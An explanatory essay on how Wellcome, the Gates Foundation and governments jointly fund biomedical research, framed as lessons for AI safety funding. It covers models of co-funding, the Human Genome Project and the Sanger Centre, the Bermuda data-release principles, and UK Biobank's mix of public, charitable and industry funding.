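# Biomedical co-funding by Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and governments, and its lessons for AI safety funding

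## Who the funders are and how they combine money

In biomedical co-funding, two or more independent funders, typically a charity and one or more governments, pay for the same research or health programme under some agreement about its aims. Since the early 1990s, the Wellcome Trust in London, the Gates Foundation in Seattle and a changing group of governments have jointly funded some of the largest projects in medicine, including the sequencing of the human genome and the campaign to eradicate polio. Joint funding raises the questions of who decides what the research is for and what keeps a charity and a state working together once their interests diverge.

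AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments, charities and AI companies have begun to fund some of this work together, so its funders now face the same questions. They can draw on more than thirty years of co-funding in biomedicine, where outsiders can examine the budgets, board rules and results.

### Wellcome

Sir Henry Wellcome, who had made a fortune in pharmaceuticals, created the Wellcome Trust through his will in 1936. Its investment portfolio, which is its only source of funds, was worth £39.9 billion on 30 September 2025, according to the trust's *Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its charitable spending in the year to that date was £1.9 billion, up from £1.6 billion the year before. The portfolio returned 10.2 per cent that year, so the trust's wealth grew even after this spending.

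Wellcome plans to spend £16 billion over the ten years to 2032. It spent £5.2 billion in the first three years, leaving £10.8 billion for the remaining seven, or about £1.5 billion a year. Spending in 2024/25 was well above that rate. Either Wellcome will exceed its plan or its spending will fall, and a partner planning a long programme around the latest figure should allow for both.

Nobody outside Wellcome votes on where its money goes. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, enforces charity law but does not choose research topics. According to Wellcome's *Our governance*, the Board of Governors is responsible for adopting the long-term strategy and priorities, while outside experts review applications and sit on the committees that shortlist and interview applicants. The experts influence who gets a grant, but the governors decide which problems receive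 money. This priority-setting power matters more in a partnership. The current priorities are mental health, infectious disease, and climate and health, alongside a broad programme of discovery research.

Julia Gillard, who chairs the board, credits the portfolio with making Wellcome "truly independent". Financially that is hard to dispute, but some board members have ties to government. Gillard is a former prime minister of Australia, and Wellcome's *Board of Governors* also lists Sir Stephen Lovegrove, a former UK National Security Adviser, and Ijeoma Uchegbu, a professor who sits on the council of one of Britain's public research funders. None of this gives a minister a say in Wellcome's grants, but some governors know from experience how government co-funders work.

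### The Gates Foundation

Control of the Gates Foundation rests more with one person. The foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 list Bill Gates as its only trustee. Gates, chief executive Mark Suzman and five independent members sit on a board that provides strategic oversight. The separate Gates Foundation Trust holds the endowment. The foundation explains that Gates is also the trust's trustee, and that no one else on the foundation's board or staff has any influence over how the trust invests. The foundation's interest in the trust was worth $89.2 billion at the end of 2025.

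In January 2026 the Gates Foundation's board endorsed a budget of $9 billion a year, compared with expenses of $8.1 billion in 2025 (Gates Foundation, 2026). About 70 per cent goes to global health. The board also capped running costs at $1.25 billion a year, which will remove up to 500 posts by 2030. Suzman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not expect the annual budget ever to fall below $9 billion.

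The Gates Foundation will close on 31 December 2045. Bill Gates announced the date in May 2025, together with a plan to spend a further $200 billion by then, twice what the foundation had spent in its first 25 years. Today's endowment covers less than half of that sum. The rest has to come from investment returns and from Gates, who has promised the foundation virtually all of his remaining wealth. Governments that rely on the foundation's money can probably expect high spending until 2045, but they will need another source of funding after that.

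The Gates Foundation gives applicants less room to propose their own problems than many research funders do. It says that in most cases its staff choose an organisation and invite it to submit a proposal on a specific foundation priority, such as tuberculosis prevention. It also awards some grants through open calls.

A funder with an endowment doesn't answer to voters, but it can still depend on individual donors. *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the American investor Warren Buffett had given the foundation about that amount when he ended his annual gifts in July 2026. He is leaving his fortune to charities that his family runs. *The Gates Foundation met with Epstein about 30 times despite staff concerns* (Pollard, 2026) reported Buffett as saying that the decision had more to do with his children's readiness to manage the money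 than with Gates's "distasteful" association with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. An outside law firm that reviewed the association for the foundation found that Gates and foundation staff met Epstein about 30 times between 2011 and 2014, partly to discuss a public health fund that was never created. Employees warned at the time that the meetings could harm the foundation's reputation. The firm found no evidence that the foundation had paid Epstein or done anything illegal. The foundation has since added independent board members, but Gates is still the only trustee, so partners that take his money also depend on his judgement.

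### The public bodies

Four kinds of public body regularly take part in these partnerships. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research, with a budget of more than $40 billion a year, over four times the Gates Foundation's total spending. The Medical Research Council (MRC) is its much smaller British counterpart and is part of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. Aid ministries, such as Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, pay for health programmes in poorer countries, as the US Agency for International Development did until the US government closed it in 2025. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, sets technical standards and brings governments together, but is seldom the main funder. It depends on dues and donations from its member states and on gifts from other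 donors, including the Gates Foundation.

Government funders have to win their money repeatedly, because legislatures vote on budgets, usually every year. Auditors check the spending, ministers must defend failures in public, and an election can put people in charge who never wanted the programme. Foreign aid is especially exposed to these pressures. Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said in an interview for Semafor's *Gates Foundation CEO says philanthropists are ‘losing the argument’* in February 2026 that it has become "very easy in rich countries" to attack aid as one large sum that competes with needs at home. IT-Online's report on his annual letter put the recent fall in foreign aid at more than 25 per cent. Suzman has an interest in defending aid, since much of what his foundation pays for would not work without government money, but the cuts are real, and John-Arne Røttingen,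 the chief executive of Wellcome, also wrote of the "critical gaps" they have left in support for the most vulnerable.

Foundations can commit money without parliamentary approval, as Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation did when they set up a £37 million consortium to look for new antibiotics. "We shouldn't replicate being a government funder," Fraser Simpson, Wellcome's associate director of strategy, told charity lawyers in an October 2026 speech, reported in Civil Society's *Large foundations must ‘be braver’ and ‘take risks others cannot’* (2026). He thinks foundations can take a long view, back unproven ideas, and use their money to attract money from others.

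That is a funder's account of its own strengths. The same freedom means that citizens who think Wellcome has chosen the wrong diseases can't vote out its governors, as they could a government. States also have things no endowment can buy: the power to tax, clinics and health workers across a whole country, and the authority to license vaccines. Foundations will usually need a government's help to get their discoveries to patients, and governments may welcome a foundation as a partner in risky projects because it can more easily accept failure.

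### Forms of co-funding

The smaller partner's influence depends heavily on the form of the agreement. Suppose a health ministry has 90 units of money for malaria research and a foundation has 10.

Under parallel funding, each funder pays its own grantees under its own rules, and the two coordinate only their aims and standards. The foundation fully controls its 10 units but has no control over the ministry's 90. It can still achieve a lot with its 10 by checking what the ministry supports and funding something the ministry has missed.

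Under matched funding, a fixed ratio ties each funder's payment to the other's. At one to one, the ministry matches the foundation's 10 units with 10 of its own 90, so the joint programme is worth 20. If both must agree before any money is spent, the foundation can block twice what it pays. At nine to one, the ministry contributes all 90 of its units, and each unit the foundation withdraws also removes nine of the ministry's. These ratios may overstate the foundation's influence. If the ministry would have spent the same sum on the same work anyway, the match has not increased its spending, although it may have given the foundation a say in the details.

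In a pooled fund, both funders pay into one account, which a single body spends under a shared board. Each funder's influence then depends on the voting rule. If votes are proportional to contributions and a simple majority decides, the ministry wins every disagreement, and the foundation is worse off than under parallel funding, where it directed its own 10 units. If each funder has one vote and both must agree, the foundation has as much say with its 10 units as the ministry has with its 90.

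| Form | Size of joint programme | Units the foundation directs alone | Units the foundation can block | Units the programme loses if the foundation leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel funding | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Matched, one to one | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Matched, nine to one | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pooled, votes by money | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pooled, one vote each | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

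A ministry probably would not accept a nine-to-one match or equal votes for the money alone. It might if the foundation also brought expertise, speed or a willingness to take the blame for failures.

Real boards tend to have more than two members. Many give seats to constituencies, which are groups of similar members, such as donor governments. If donor governments hold three seats, governments of countries with malaria hold three, and the foundation holds one, the foundation has only a seventh of the votes but casts the deciding vote whenever the two groups of governments oppose each other.

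A funder in a pool can also try to earmark its contribution, restricting it to a particular purpose, place or condition. An earmark increases total spending on that purpose only if it exceeds what the pool's board would otherwise have spent on it. Suppose the foundation reserves its 10 units for infant vaccines. If the board had planned to spend 15 units on those vaccines, it can count the 10 towards the 15 and leave its plans unchanged. If it had planned to spend only 4, it must spend at least 6 more.

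Funders also have to choose whether to pay for research in advance (push funding) or only when someone delivers a specified result (pull funding). Either can be combined with any of the forms above, and a small funder can use one to strengthen the other.

Suppose the ministry promises its 90 units to the first company that delivers a malaria vaccine of a stated quality. A company expects the research to cost 20 and puts its chance of success at 30 per cent. Leaving manufacturing costs aside, the expected reward is 0.3 × 90 = 27, so the attempt is worth making. But the work takes years, and the company thinks there is only an even chance that the promise will survive the next election. That cuts the expected reward to 13.5, and the company stays out. If the foundation then pays half the research cost with its 10 units, as push funding, the company has only 10 of its own at stake. This is less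 than 13.5, so it goes ahead.

The foundation has made it possible for the ministry's 90 units to be used and has chosen which company gets the help. It has also taken on half of the possible loss. If the vaccine fails, the foundation and the company each lose 10 units, while the ministry pays nothing. The ministry still decides what sort of vaccine the 90 units will buy, because it writes the specification. An advance market commitment, such as the one that donors made for pneumococcal vaccines, addresses the company's doubt more directly by making the promise to subsidise purchases binding.

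### Five tests for comparing partnerships

The real partnerships mix these forms and often change them over time. Five tests allow a comparison all the same.

1. What share of the money does each funder pay? Contributions, which are sums under a signed agreement, count for more here than pledges, which are sums that a funder has announced in public. A funder's share at the start can also differ greatly from its share ten years on.

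2. What share of the votes does each funder hold? The number of seats means little without the voting rule, as the foundation with one seat in seven shows. Some partnerships have no common board, and then the answer is that each funder votes only on its own money.

3. Who writes the priorities? A board usually votes on a plan that somebody else has drafted. A funder that pays for the drafting, or lends the staff who do it, may shape the outcome more than its votes suggest. This influence is the hardest to measure, because minutes record decisions and rarely the options that nobody put forward.

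4. How does a funder leave? It may go at the end of a grant, after a lost election or on a date fixed years ahead, as the Gates Foundation will. The best-prepared departures include a transition, the planned transfer of a programme's cost and management from an outside funder to a government. A partnership that cannot survive one member's exit gives that member a hold over all the others, whether or not it ever threatens to go.

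5. What did the partners deliver? Genomes, vaccine doses and new drugs are fairly easy to count. Lives saved are an estimate, which depends on a guess about what would have happened without the programme, and the estimate often comes from the partnership itself. It is harder still to show that joint funding achieved more than the same funders would have achieved apart.

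## The Human Genome Project and Wellcome's Sanger Centre

The Human Genome Project set out to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA and publish the result. It ran from 1990 to 2003 and eventually involved 20 centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. A committee of the US National Research Council had recommended a 15-year project at about $200 million a year, a huge sum for biology at the time.

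The project's funders worked in parallel. The NIH and the US Department of Energy paid for the American centres, Wellcome and the MRC paid for the British one, and each funder managed its own centres. *The Human Genome Project* (2003), by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who ran the project for the NIH, Wellcome and the Department of Energy, reports that it had no "project-wide centralized financial authority". The funders' shares were very uneven, with the NIH and Wellcome together paying for 90 per cent of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a historical study by Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018).

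Wellcome joined the Human Genome Project because an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, tried in the early 1990s to hire John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St Louis to sequence the human genome for a company. The two biologists were already sequencing the DNA of a small worm with money from the MRC and the NIH. Morgan (2011) recalls in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* that James Watson, who then led the NIH's genome programme, warned the MRC that it might lose Sulston. Wellcome had recently refused to fund the worm sequencing because it doubted the work's medical value, but in 1992 it agreed to a joint venture with the MRC. Wellcome bought a disused engineering site at Hinxton, near Cambridge, and set up its first research station, the Sanger Centre, with Sulston as director. The MRC continued to fund the worm sequencing, and Wellcome funded the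 sequencing of human and yeast DNA.

### The 1995 decision

At the end of 1994 the public databases held less than 1 per cent of the human genome. *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002), a memoir in which Sulston does not claim to be neutral, describes Waterston's plan to sequence it faster. His laboratory and Sulston's were each sequencing ten million letters a year or fewer. Waterston thought each could reach 200 million, for about $20 million a year, if they accepted 99.9 per cent accuracy at first and raised it to 99.99 per cent later. The two laboratories would each sequence a third of the genome and leave the remaining third to others. Sulston presented the plan to Wellcome and the MRC on 1 December 1994.

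In 1995 the Sanger Centre formally applied to the two funders for £147.2 million over seven years to sequence a third of the genome to the higher standard. Sulston understood that they would share the cost equally. In September a joint committee inspected the centre. Its chairman, Mike Dexter, also chaired the MRC board that would consider the bid. Eric Lander, who ran the genome centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, attended as an observer for the NIH and questioned the costings at length. He thought the bid was premature because the laboratories should first spend a couple of years on automation that would let them expand twentyfold. He was also planning a large sequencing operation of his own and had already agreed to collaborate with the applicants.

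Dexter told Sulston that the committee supported the idea of sequencing a third of the genome but would not recommend the full sum. Wellcome then gave about £60 million to sequence one-sixth. The MRC gave £10 million over five years, partly to finish the worm genome. The government's Office of Science and Technology had supplied this money specially, at £2 million a year, on top of the MRC's existing budget.

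Diana Dunstan, the MRC's director of research management, attributed the decision to the MRC's other commitments. Long-term grants to its own units took up almost the whole budget, so paying half the cost of the Sanger Centre's programme would have left very little for anything new. Dai Rees, who headed the MRC, said that Wellcome's plans for the science and the Hinxton site had outgrown anything "realistic in terms of the public purse". The MRC also had to compete with other research councils for money and could not make promises before the government had decided. It could express only "informal intentions", which Rees thought had made it look reluctant.

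Michael Morgan, who managed Wellcome's part of the project, and Dexter, who later became Wellcome's director, disagreed about whether the MRC should have paid half. Morgan said the review had given the MRC no reason to pay less. Wellcome wanted to take the risk, he said, but £60 million was already a large share of its budget and it could not cover the MRC's half as well. The grant was the biggest Wellcome had ever made. Dexter defended the smaller award, arguing that machines were improving and that waiting two or three years would save money. Morgan said that costs "were not the issue". Morgan is the better source on Wellcome's motives, because Dexter was working for the MRC's side of the review at the time.

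Sulston is sure that waiting was a mistake. He points out that the existing method worked in the end, and that its cost fell from £0.50 a letter to under £0.10 in five years. But the same fall in cost supports Dexter's case for waiting. The NIH was cautious too. It gave Waterston a quarter of what he had requested for the first year, and in April 1996 it announced pilot grants to six laboratories, worth about $20 million in the first year. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson at the NIH, still defends this approach because the newer centres had to learn to produce accurate sequence before they could expand.

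The partnership failed because the MRC could not promise a large sum for seven years, not because the government was slow. The MRC had won its extra £10 million quickly, and by Sulston's account the British government was the first body anywhere to put money into the accelerated plan. Wellcome had no contractual obligation to match the MRC's funding, but the programme still shrank much as it would have under a one-to-one match. The MRC became a minor partner and soon had no seat on the board of Genome Research Limited, the company that manages the centre.

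### The Bermuda Principles

With no central authority, laboratories in different countries could waste money by sequencing the same stretch of DNA. Many were concentrating on regions that might contain genes for cancer or other major diseases. Laboratories could also keep their results private while they looked for something to patent.

Wellcome invited about 50 scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda from 25 to 28 February 1996 to settle both problems. The laboratories arrived with written claims to parts of the genome, negotiated over the overlaps, and recorded the results on a public website. A year later they agreed to limit each centre's claims to about three times the sequence it had released in the previous year, which made it harder to reserve a chromosome without sequencing it.

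Sulston and Waterston led the final session, on data, and Sulston wrote out the proposed rules. Centres would automatically release every assembled stretch of sequence longer than 1,000 letters, preferably each day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. These rules became known as the Bermuda Principles and are usually summarised as a duty to publish within 24 hours. The American agencies had previously allowed centres six months to release their data.

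Maxson Jones and colleagues trace daily release to the worm researchers, who shared unfinished data to check its quality and avoid duplicating work. There was a further reason to release human DNA sequences, because publication makes it much harder for anyone to claim a sequence as a new invention, as several companies were trying to do.

The drug company Merck had already funded public data for this reason. Firms such as Incyte and Human Genome Sciences were collecting short fragments of active genes and seeking patents on them. Human Genome Sciences had also given Merck's competitor SmithKline Beecham exclusive early access to a large collection. Alan Williamson, a vice-president at Merck, feared that broad patents on genes nobody yet understood would delay drug development. In 1994 Merck announced that it would fund a public database, the Merck Gene Index. Waterston's laboratory produced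 the fragments and placed them in a public database within 48 hours, and Merck got no special access. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck gave its competitors free data, but made it harder for anyone to charge Merck for using those genes.

The Bermuda rules had serious critics. Maynard Olson, who ran an American centre and did not want to patent sequences, boycotted the meeting. He said scientists needed more than a day to find out whether a machine had been working properly. Craig Venter, who headed The Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, argued in *Science* with his colleague Mark Adams that scientists should be cautious about releasing unreviewed data. They opposed imposing nightly release on every laboratory, but did not object to it at centres that had chosen it. In practice the rule was flexible, and some centres were still releasing data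 only every three months in 1997.

The official reports call the vote unanimous, but Olson doubts that even a majority was in favour. Most of those who raised their hands had no power to bind their governments, so the principles gained force when funders wrote them into grants. Wellcome did so in 1996. That April, the NIH told its pilot centres to release data "as rapidly as possible", but it could not forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities patent inventions they make with federal money. Instead, it discouraged patents on raw sequence and said it would watch for them. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own data policies. Morgan writes that labs and countries had to accept the principles to stay in the "club", and the two funders with 90 per cent of the sequencing money could enforce that.

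### 8 to 15 May 1998

By the spring of 1998 the Sanger Centre had prepared a new bid to raise its share of the genome from a sixth to a third. Wellcome's governors were due to consider it on 13 May.

On Friday 8 May, Venter met Collins and the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, at Dulles Airport near Washington. He told them that he was starting a company, named Celera Genomics a few months later, to sequence the human genome within three years. Perkin-Elmer, whose subsidiary made the sequencing machines in almost all the public laboratories, was investing at least $300 million and would supply 230 of the subsidiary's newest machines. Morgan had heard a rumour of the plan several days earlier. At first he thought Wellcome's governors would see no point in spending more on a job that somebody else was about to do.

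*The New York Times* reported the plan on Sunday 10 May and suggested that Congress might ask why it should keep funding the public project. At a press conference in Washington the next day, with Collins and Varmus beside him, Venter proposed that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead. He put his costs at about a tenth of the project's $3 billion budget. The comparison overstated Celera's cost advantage, since the public budget also covered other species, new technology and research on ethics. Celera planned to stop at a draft with gaps, whereas the public centres had promised a finished sequence.

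The leaders of the public project met on 12 May at Cold Spring Harbor, a research centre in New York State. Venter repeated his suggestion about the mouse to the heads of the other laboratories, and Watson said it was like asking them "to walk into the sea and drown".

Sulston addressed Wellcome's governors in London on 13 May. He spoke for a few minutes from a handwritten slide, to which he had added a line about Venter's company. He argued that France, Germany and Japan would only ever be minor partners, so without a large British share there would be no strong partner outside the United States, and the genome might fall into commercial hands. The governors approved the bid soon after he left the room. The announcement that day, the Sanger Institute's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing*, put the new money at £110 million over seven years and Wellcome's total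 commitment at £205 million. Wellcome also offered to discuss sequencing up to half of the genome in Britain, and said it was prepared to challenge patents based on DNA sequence alone.

Morgan and Sulston flew to New York on Thursday 14 May and found the scientists from the American laboratories despondent. Some, most insistently Lander, wanted to rush out a draft to match Celera. Others wanted to keep finishing each region as they went. The next morning, Morgan told a full auditorium that Wellcome was doubling its commitment and would go to court to contest patents on basic genomic information. The audience gave him a standing ovation.

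According to Sulston, Morgan was deliberately pressuring the NIH to spend more. Collins called the decision "a shot in the arm", and Waterston thought it helped the NIH, which had been timid at first, to "stand up a little straighter". At the end of May, Varmus told the American centres that they could get a lot of extra money if they agreed on a strategy.

At a House subcommittee hearing on 17 June, Venter said that making the sequence public was essential to his business plan and that he would seek patents on only 100 to 300 well-studied targets. He praised the public project's achievements and urged it to work with new ventures instead of competing with them. Olson replied that Venter had so far produced only a press release. The hearing did not lead members to withdraw support from the public project. In September, Collins announced that the public project would have a draft by 2001 and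 a finished sequence by 2003, two years earlier than planned.

### The sources of Wellcome's leverage

The NIH had about $15 billion a year at the time, some twenty times Wellcome's budget. Collins and colleagues describe Wellcome as a "relatively small but unfettered funder", able to commit money without the worries and delays of a political process. Its governors could vote five days after the Dulles meeting because the Sanger Centre had spent months on the bid and the reviewers had already reported. Without that preparation, the decision would probably have taken much longer, despite Wellcome's independence from politics.

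Wellcome also owned the Sanger Centre, one of the best producers, which had generated a third of all the human sequence then in existence. When a partner leaves a programme of parallel projects, only its own part is lost. Losing the Sanger Centre's part would have made the whole genome much less useful, and no other laboratory could have replaced the centre quickly. This gave Wellcome more influence than its share of the money alone would have given it.

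Wellcome's independence from Congress mattered most to the Americans. Collins feared that a Republican Congress would welcome the argument that a company could do the work better. Congress could cut the NIH's funding, but it could not stop Wellcome from publishing a third of the genome, so it could not leave the whole field to Celera.

The limits of this influence showed within months. The public laboratories cut DNA into pieces of about 150,000 letters, mapped each piece to its place on a chromosome, and then sequenced it. In the autumn of 1998 Lander proposed that large centres should sequence pieces at random and map them afterwards. Collins came round to the idea, and nobody consulted Wellcome. Sulston thought the change would wreck the agreed division of chromosomes, push out the smaller German, French and Japanese groups, and let laboratories pick out commercially valuable genes. He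 also admits that he wanted to keep the Sanger Centre's influence. In an angry email to Collins headed "Friendly fire", he said the Sanger Centre might go it alone.

They reached a compromise in Washington that December. Sulston and Waterston offered to supply mapped pieces to the other centres, and Lander could choose at random if the supply ran short. The American agencies promised to finish the chromosomes that foreign laboratories had not claimed. Sulston's email had brought the NIH back to negotiations, but neither he nor Wellcome could dictate how American centres worked.

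The Department of Energy caused a separate crisis when it drafted an agreement to collaborate with Celera on three chromosomes, on terms that broke the Bermuda Principles. The heads of the other large centres made the department's laboratory withdraw. Lander, who had opposed Sulston over the random pieces, led the attack on the agreement. Here the Bermuda Principles did more than Wellcome's money to hold the partners together, since Lander, their most forceful defender, worked for an NIH-funded centre.

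### Coordination without a common budget

The December meeting began regular cooperation among the five largest centres, known as the G5: the Sanger Centre, the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, and three NIH-funded centres at Washington University, Baylor College of Medicine and the Whitehead Institute. Their leaders held a weekly conference call. Collins and colleagues remember the first calls as "somewhat prickly", because several participants had just competed for the same grants. On each call, one centre, in rotation, explained a technical improvement to the others.

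The centres checked one another's work in a "round robin", in which two centres re-examined randomly chosen files from a third. The NIH's genome institute also received weekly reports on how much finished sequence each centre had deposited and could reassign a region if a centre fell behind, although it never had to. Eight scientists from the centres took personal responsibility for bringing the chromosomes up to the agreed standard.

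All this depended on explicit targets. The American agencies had published five-year plans since 1990, with dates, costs and measures of quality. They could enforce these targets on the American side, where the NIH increased its grants to productive centres and phased out those that fell behind, but nobody had that power over the whole consortium.

In Houston in February 1999, when the centres had sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome, Collins proposed bringing the draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. The plan required a tenfold increase in output within months, using new machines that worked badly at first. Experience suggested that attempts to more than double or triple output in a year nearly always failed. The directors accepted the plan, and by January 2000 the 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 letters a second. The public project and Celera announced their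 drafts jointly on 26 June 2000. The public centres completed the sequence in April 2003, more than two years early and for less than expected.

### Did Wellcome save the public project?

Sulston thought the American agencies might have given way to Celera without a strong foreign partner. Watson called Wellcome's decision "absolutely critical, psychologically". But both men had devoted years to the public project, and much of what they recalled was a change of mood.

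Several facts count against the stronger claim. The Sanger Centre had prepared its bid before anyone there knew of Celera, partly to match a large American expansion it expected later in 1998. Congress asked questions but did not move to cut the budget. Wellcome paid for a third of the genome, and American taxpayers paid for most of the rest.

There is also a good case that Celera deserves credit for the speed. Wellcome and the NIH both declined to pay for rapid sequencing in 1995, when they had no commercial rival, but both had accelerated within a year of Venter's announcement. Costs had fallen by then, which may explain part of the change, but Collins and colleagues themselves list Celera among the pressures behind the Houston decision. Gunn (2025), a Sanger Institute writer, says in *How our beginning is shaping our future* that the race "fuelled both sides" and led to publication two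 years early.

Competition does less to explain why the result was free. Venter had promised to release data every three months, and by Sulston's account he said in a phone call that he really wanted to get the sequence out to everyone. He also invited Sulston to join him. Celera eventually deposited its sequence in a public database, as Morgan notes, but by then anyone could download the public version for free, which must have reduced what Celera could charge for its own. It is hard to know how long Celera would have kept its promises to release data if the public project had switched to the mouse. Most likely, Celera made the public project faster, and Wellcome made it much harder for the American agencies to settle for restricted data. The evidence does not show that Wellcome saved the project.

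### The Sanger Institute today

Wellcome's final contribution to the project was £210 million, according to Wellcome's *The Human Genome Project*. Wellcome has supported the centre, now the Wellcome Sanger Institute, ever since. The institute is a wholly owned charitable subsidiary of Wellcome, according to its *Funding* page. Research councils, other charities and the European Union also give it grants.

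According to Genome Research Limited's *Annual Report and Financial Statements*, the institute had an income of £180.3 million in the year to 30 September 2025, and Wellcome provided 74 per cent of it, up from 72 per cent the year before. Wellcome is the company's only member and can appoint its directors, and Wellcome's chief executive chairs the board. When Wellcome took over management of the Hinxton campus in 2025, the company needed a separate committee to handle conflicts of interest with Wellcome.

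Wellcome currently funds the institute through five-year awards. Wellcome and the institute are working on replacing these from October 2027 with a three-year rolling budget, reviewed every year. Under the present system, the institute knows its funding for the next five years when an award begins, but for barely one year when the award is about to end. A rolling budget would keep this period more consistent, but Wellcome would be able to revise the figures annually.

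## UK Biobank and its public, charitable and industry funders

UK Biobank is a store of health records, biological samples and genetic data from half a million British volunteers. Between 2006 and 2010, volunteers aged 40 to 69 answered questions about their health and habits, were measured and gave samples such as blood at its assessment centres. They also agreed to let researchers follow their medical records for years afterwards. A scientist studying dementia can compare the early samples of volunteers who later developed it with those of people who stayed well.

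Since April 2012, approved researchers from universities and companies have used UK Biobank's data for health research in the public interest. By the time of its 2021 accounts, UK Biobank had approved more than 27,000 researchers in over 90 countries, and they had published more than 3,000 papers (UK Biobank, 2021).

### Founders and critics

Wellcome and the MRC agreed to contribute equally to UK Biobank, which they had failed to do for the Sanger Centre in 1995. A health minister told Parliament in September 2003 that each would contribute up to £28 million and the Department of Health £5 million (Hansard, 2003). That made a total of up to £61 million, 46 per cent of it from Wellcome. The Scottish Executive offered another £0.5 million, and the Northwest Regional Development Agency was also among the founders. The £28 million was much easier for the MRC to promise than half of the Sanger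 Centre's bid, which would have cost it more than £70 million.

UK Biobank is a charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. Its board answers to the members, Wellcome and the MRC. UK Biobank's *Our funding* puts its core funding, which pays for things like recruitment and data management, at around £180 million, with commitments until 2029. Wellcome's core grants total £80 million over 25 years, according to a breakdown by UK Biobank.

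Critics objected to the project's design as well as its cost. When recruitment began, Pharmafile's *World’s biggest DNA project launched* reported fears that the project lacked focus and that the money could do more good elsewhere. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had already complained in 2003 that the funders had put together a scientific case for a politically driven project. UK Biobank did not target a particular disease, and many volunteers would have to grow old before researchers could learn much from their samples. The main argument for the design was its size. If one volunteer in a hundred develops a disease, half a million volunteers yield 5,000 cases, and researchers don't have to choose the disease in advance.

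Researchers have used the data heavily since 2012, which has largely answered the complaint about focus, though it doesn't prove that £61 million would have achieved less elsewhere. A more lasting weakness is that only about one in twenty of the people invited took part, and they were healthier than average, so the data are a poor guide to how common a disease is in Britain.

### Company money for a head start

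The founding budget did not cover sequencing half a million people. In March 2017 the American company Regeneron and Britain's GSK agreed to sequence the exomes of the first 50,000. The exome is the small part of the genome that carries the instructions for making proteins, so sequencing it is a cheap way to look for drug targets. In January 2018 UK Biobank announced that AbbVie, Alnylam, AstraZeneca, Biogen and Pfizer would each contribute $10 million so that Regeneron could sequence everyone else sooner. Takeda and Bristol Myers Squibb later contributed the same amount each, according to Pfizer. Together the seven paid $70 million towards a cost that Fierce Biotech's *Big biopharmas unite to sequence 500,000 exomes* put at about $100 million.

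In return, the consortium's members had exclusive access to the data for 6 to 12 months, Lincoln Daily News reported. UK Biobank had said the money would let other researchers use the data in 2019 instead of 2022. Those researchers got the first 50,000 exomes in 2019, but the final batch, which took the total past 470,000, came out only in July 2022, the year given in the slower plan. By then, they had been working on large parts of the data for some time.

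Public, charitable and industry funders shared the cost of sequencing the whole genomes of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers. The MRC first spent £30 million on a pilot with 50,000 of them. In September 2019 a larger group committed £200 million to sequence the other 450,000. UK Biobank announced that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and Wellcome gave half of this, £50 million each, and that Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson gave the other half in equal shares. The Sanger Institute, which Wellcome owns, and deCODE genetics in Iceland, which Amgen owns, each sequenced half of the samples, so two of the six funders were partly paying their own subsidiaries.

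The four companies got nine months of exclusive access, according to UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*. UK Biobank released the first 200,000 genomes to other researchers in November 2021 and the full set in November 2023, some months later than forecast in the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Whole genome sequencing data on 200000 UK Biobank participants*.

The project cost about £444 a genome. UKRI and Wellcome could have sequenced some 225,000 people on their own for their £100 million. Accepting a nine-month wait doubled that number. Each company got access to £200 million worth of data for an eighth of that amount. Nine months is short compared with the decade or more it takes to develop a drug, but it may be long enough for a company to find a gene that protects against a disease and file a patent on a way of imitating it. UK Biobank does not forbid such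 patents, though it requires all users to publish their findings and return their results for others to use.

Proteins came next, because they can show what the body was doing when a volunteer gave blood, whereas DNA shows only what the volunteer inherited. Thirteen companies, including AstraZeneca, GSK, Pfizer and Regeneron, paid to measure nearly 3,000 proteins in about 54,000 volunteers, and other researchers got the results in 2023. In January 2025 a consortium of 14 companies began extending the work to about 5,400 proteins and all half a million volunteers, again in return for seeing the results first. *UK Biobank partners with industry on 'most detailed' immune map* (pharmaphorum, October 2026) reported a new industry partnership to study the immune system.

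UK Biobank has also raised money through matched gifts. In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the investor Ken Griffin together gave £16 million, which the British government matched. Amazon's cloud business gave £8 million in computing credits in 2024, which the government also matched. Unless the government would have given UK Biobank the first £16 million anyway, Schmidt and Griffin's gifts led it to spend that much public research money on an institution they had chosen.

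### The SNP Consortium

Drug companies have sometimes funded shared data without getting early access to it. In April 1999 ten of them joined Wellcome in the SNP Consortium, which set out to map single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), the single letters at which people's DNA commonly differs. Wellcome put in $14 million and the companies about $3 million each. The consortium published its results on the internet, and its members saw them no earlier than anyone else. It also filed patent applications that it never meant to enforce, to establish dates of discovery and stop others from patenting the same SNPs. The original target was 300,000 SNPs, and by February 2001 the consortium and the public genome project had together mapped 1.4 million.

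Like Merck with its gene index, these companies were paying to keep rivals from patenting DNA that any firm could study. UK Biobank couldn't sell that protection, because nobody could sequence its volunteers' samples without its permission. A company that declined to pay £25 million would lose only time, since it could apply for the same data later like any other user. UK Biobank therefore probably had to offer companies some private reward to get the money.

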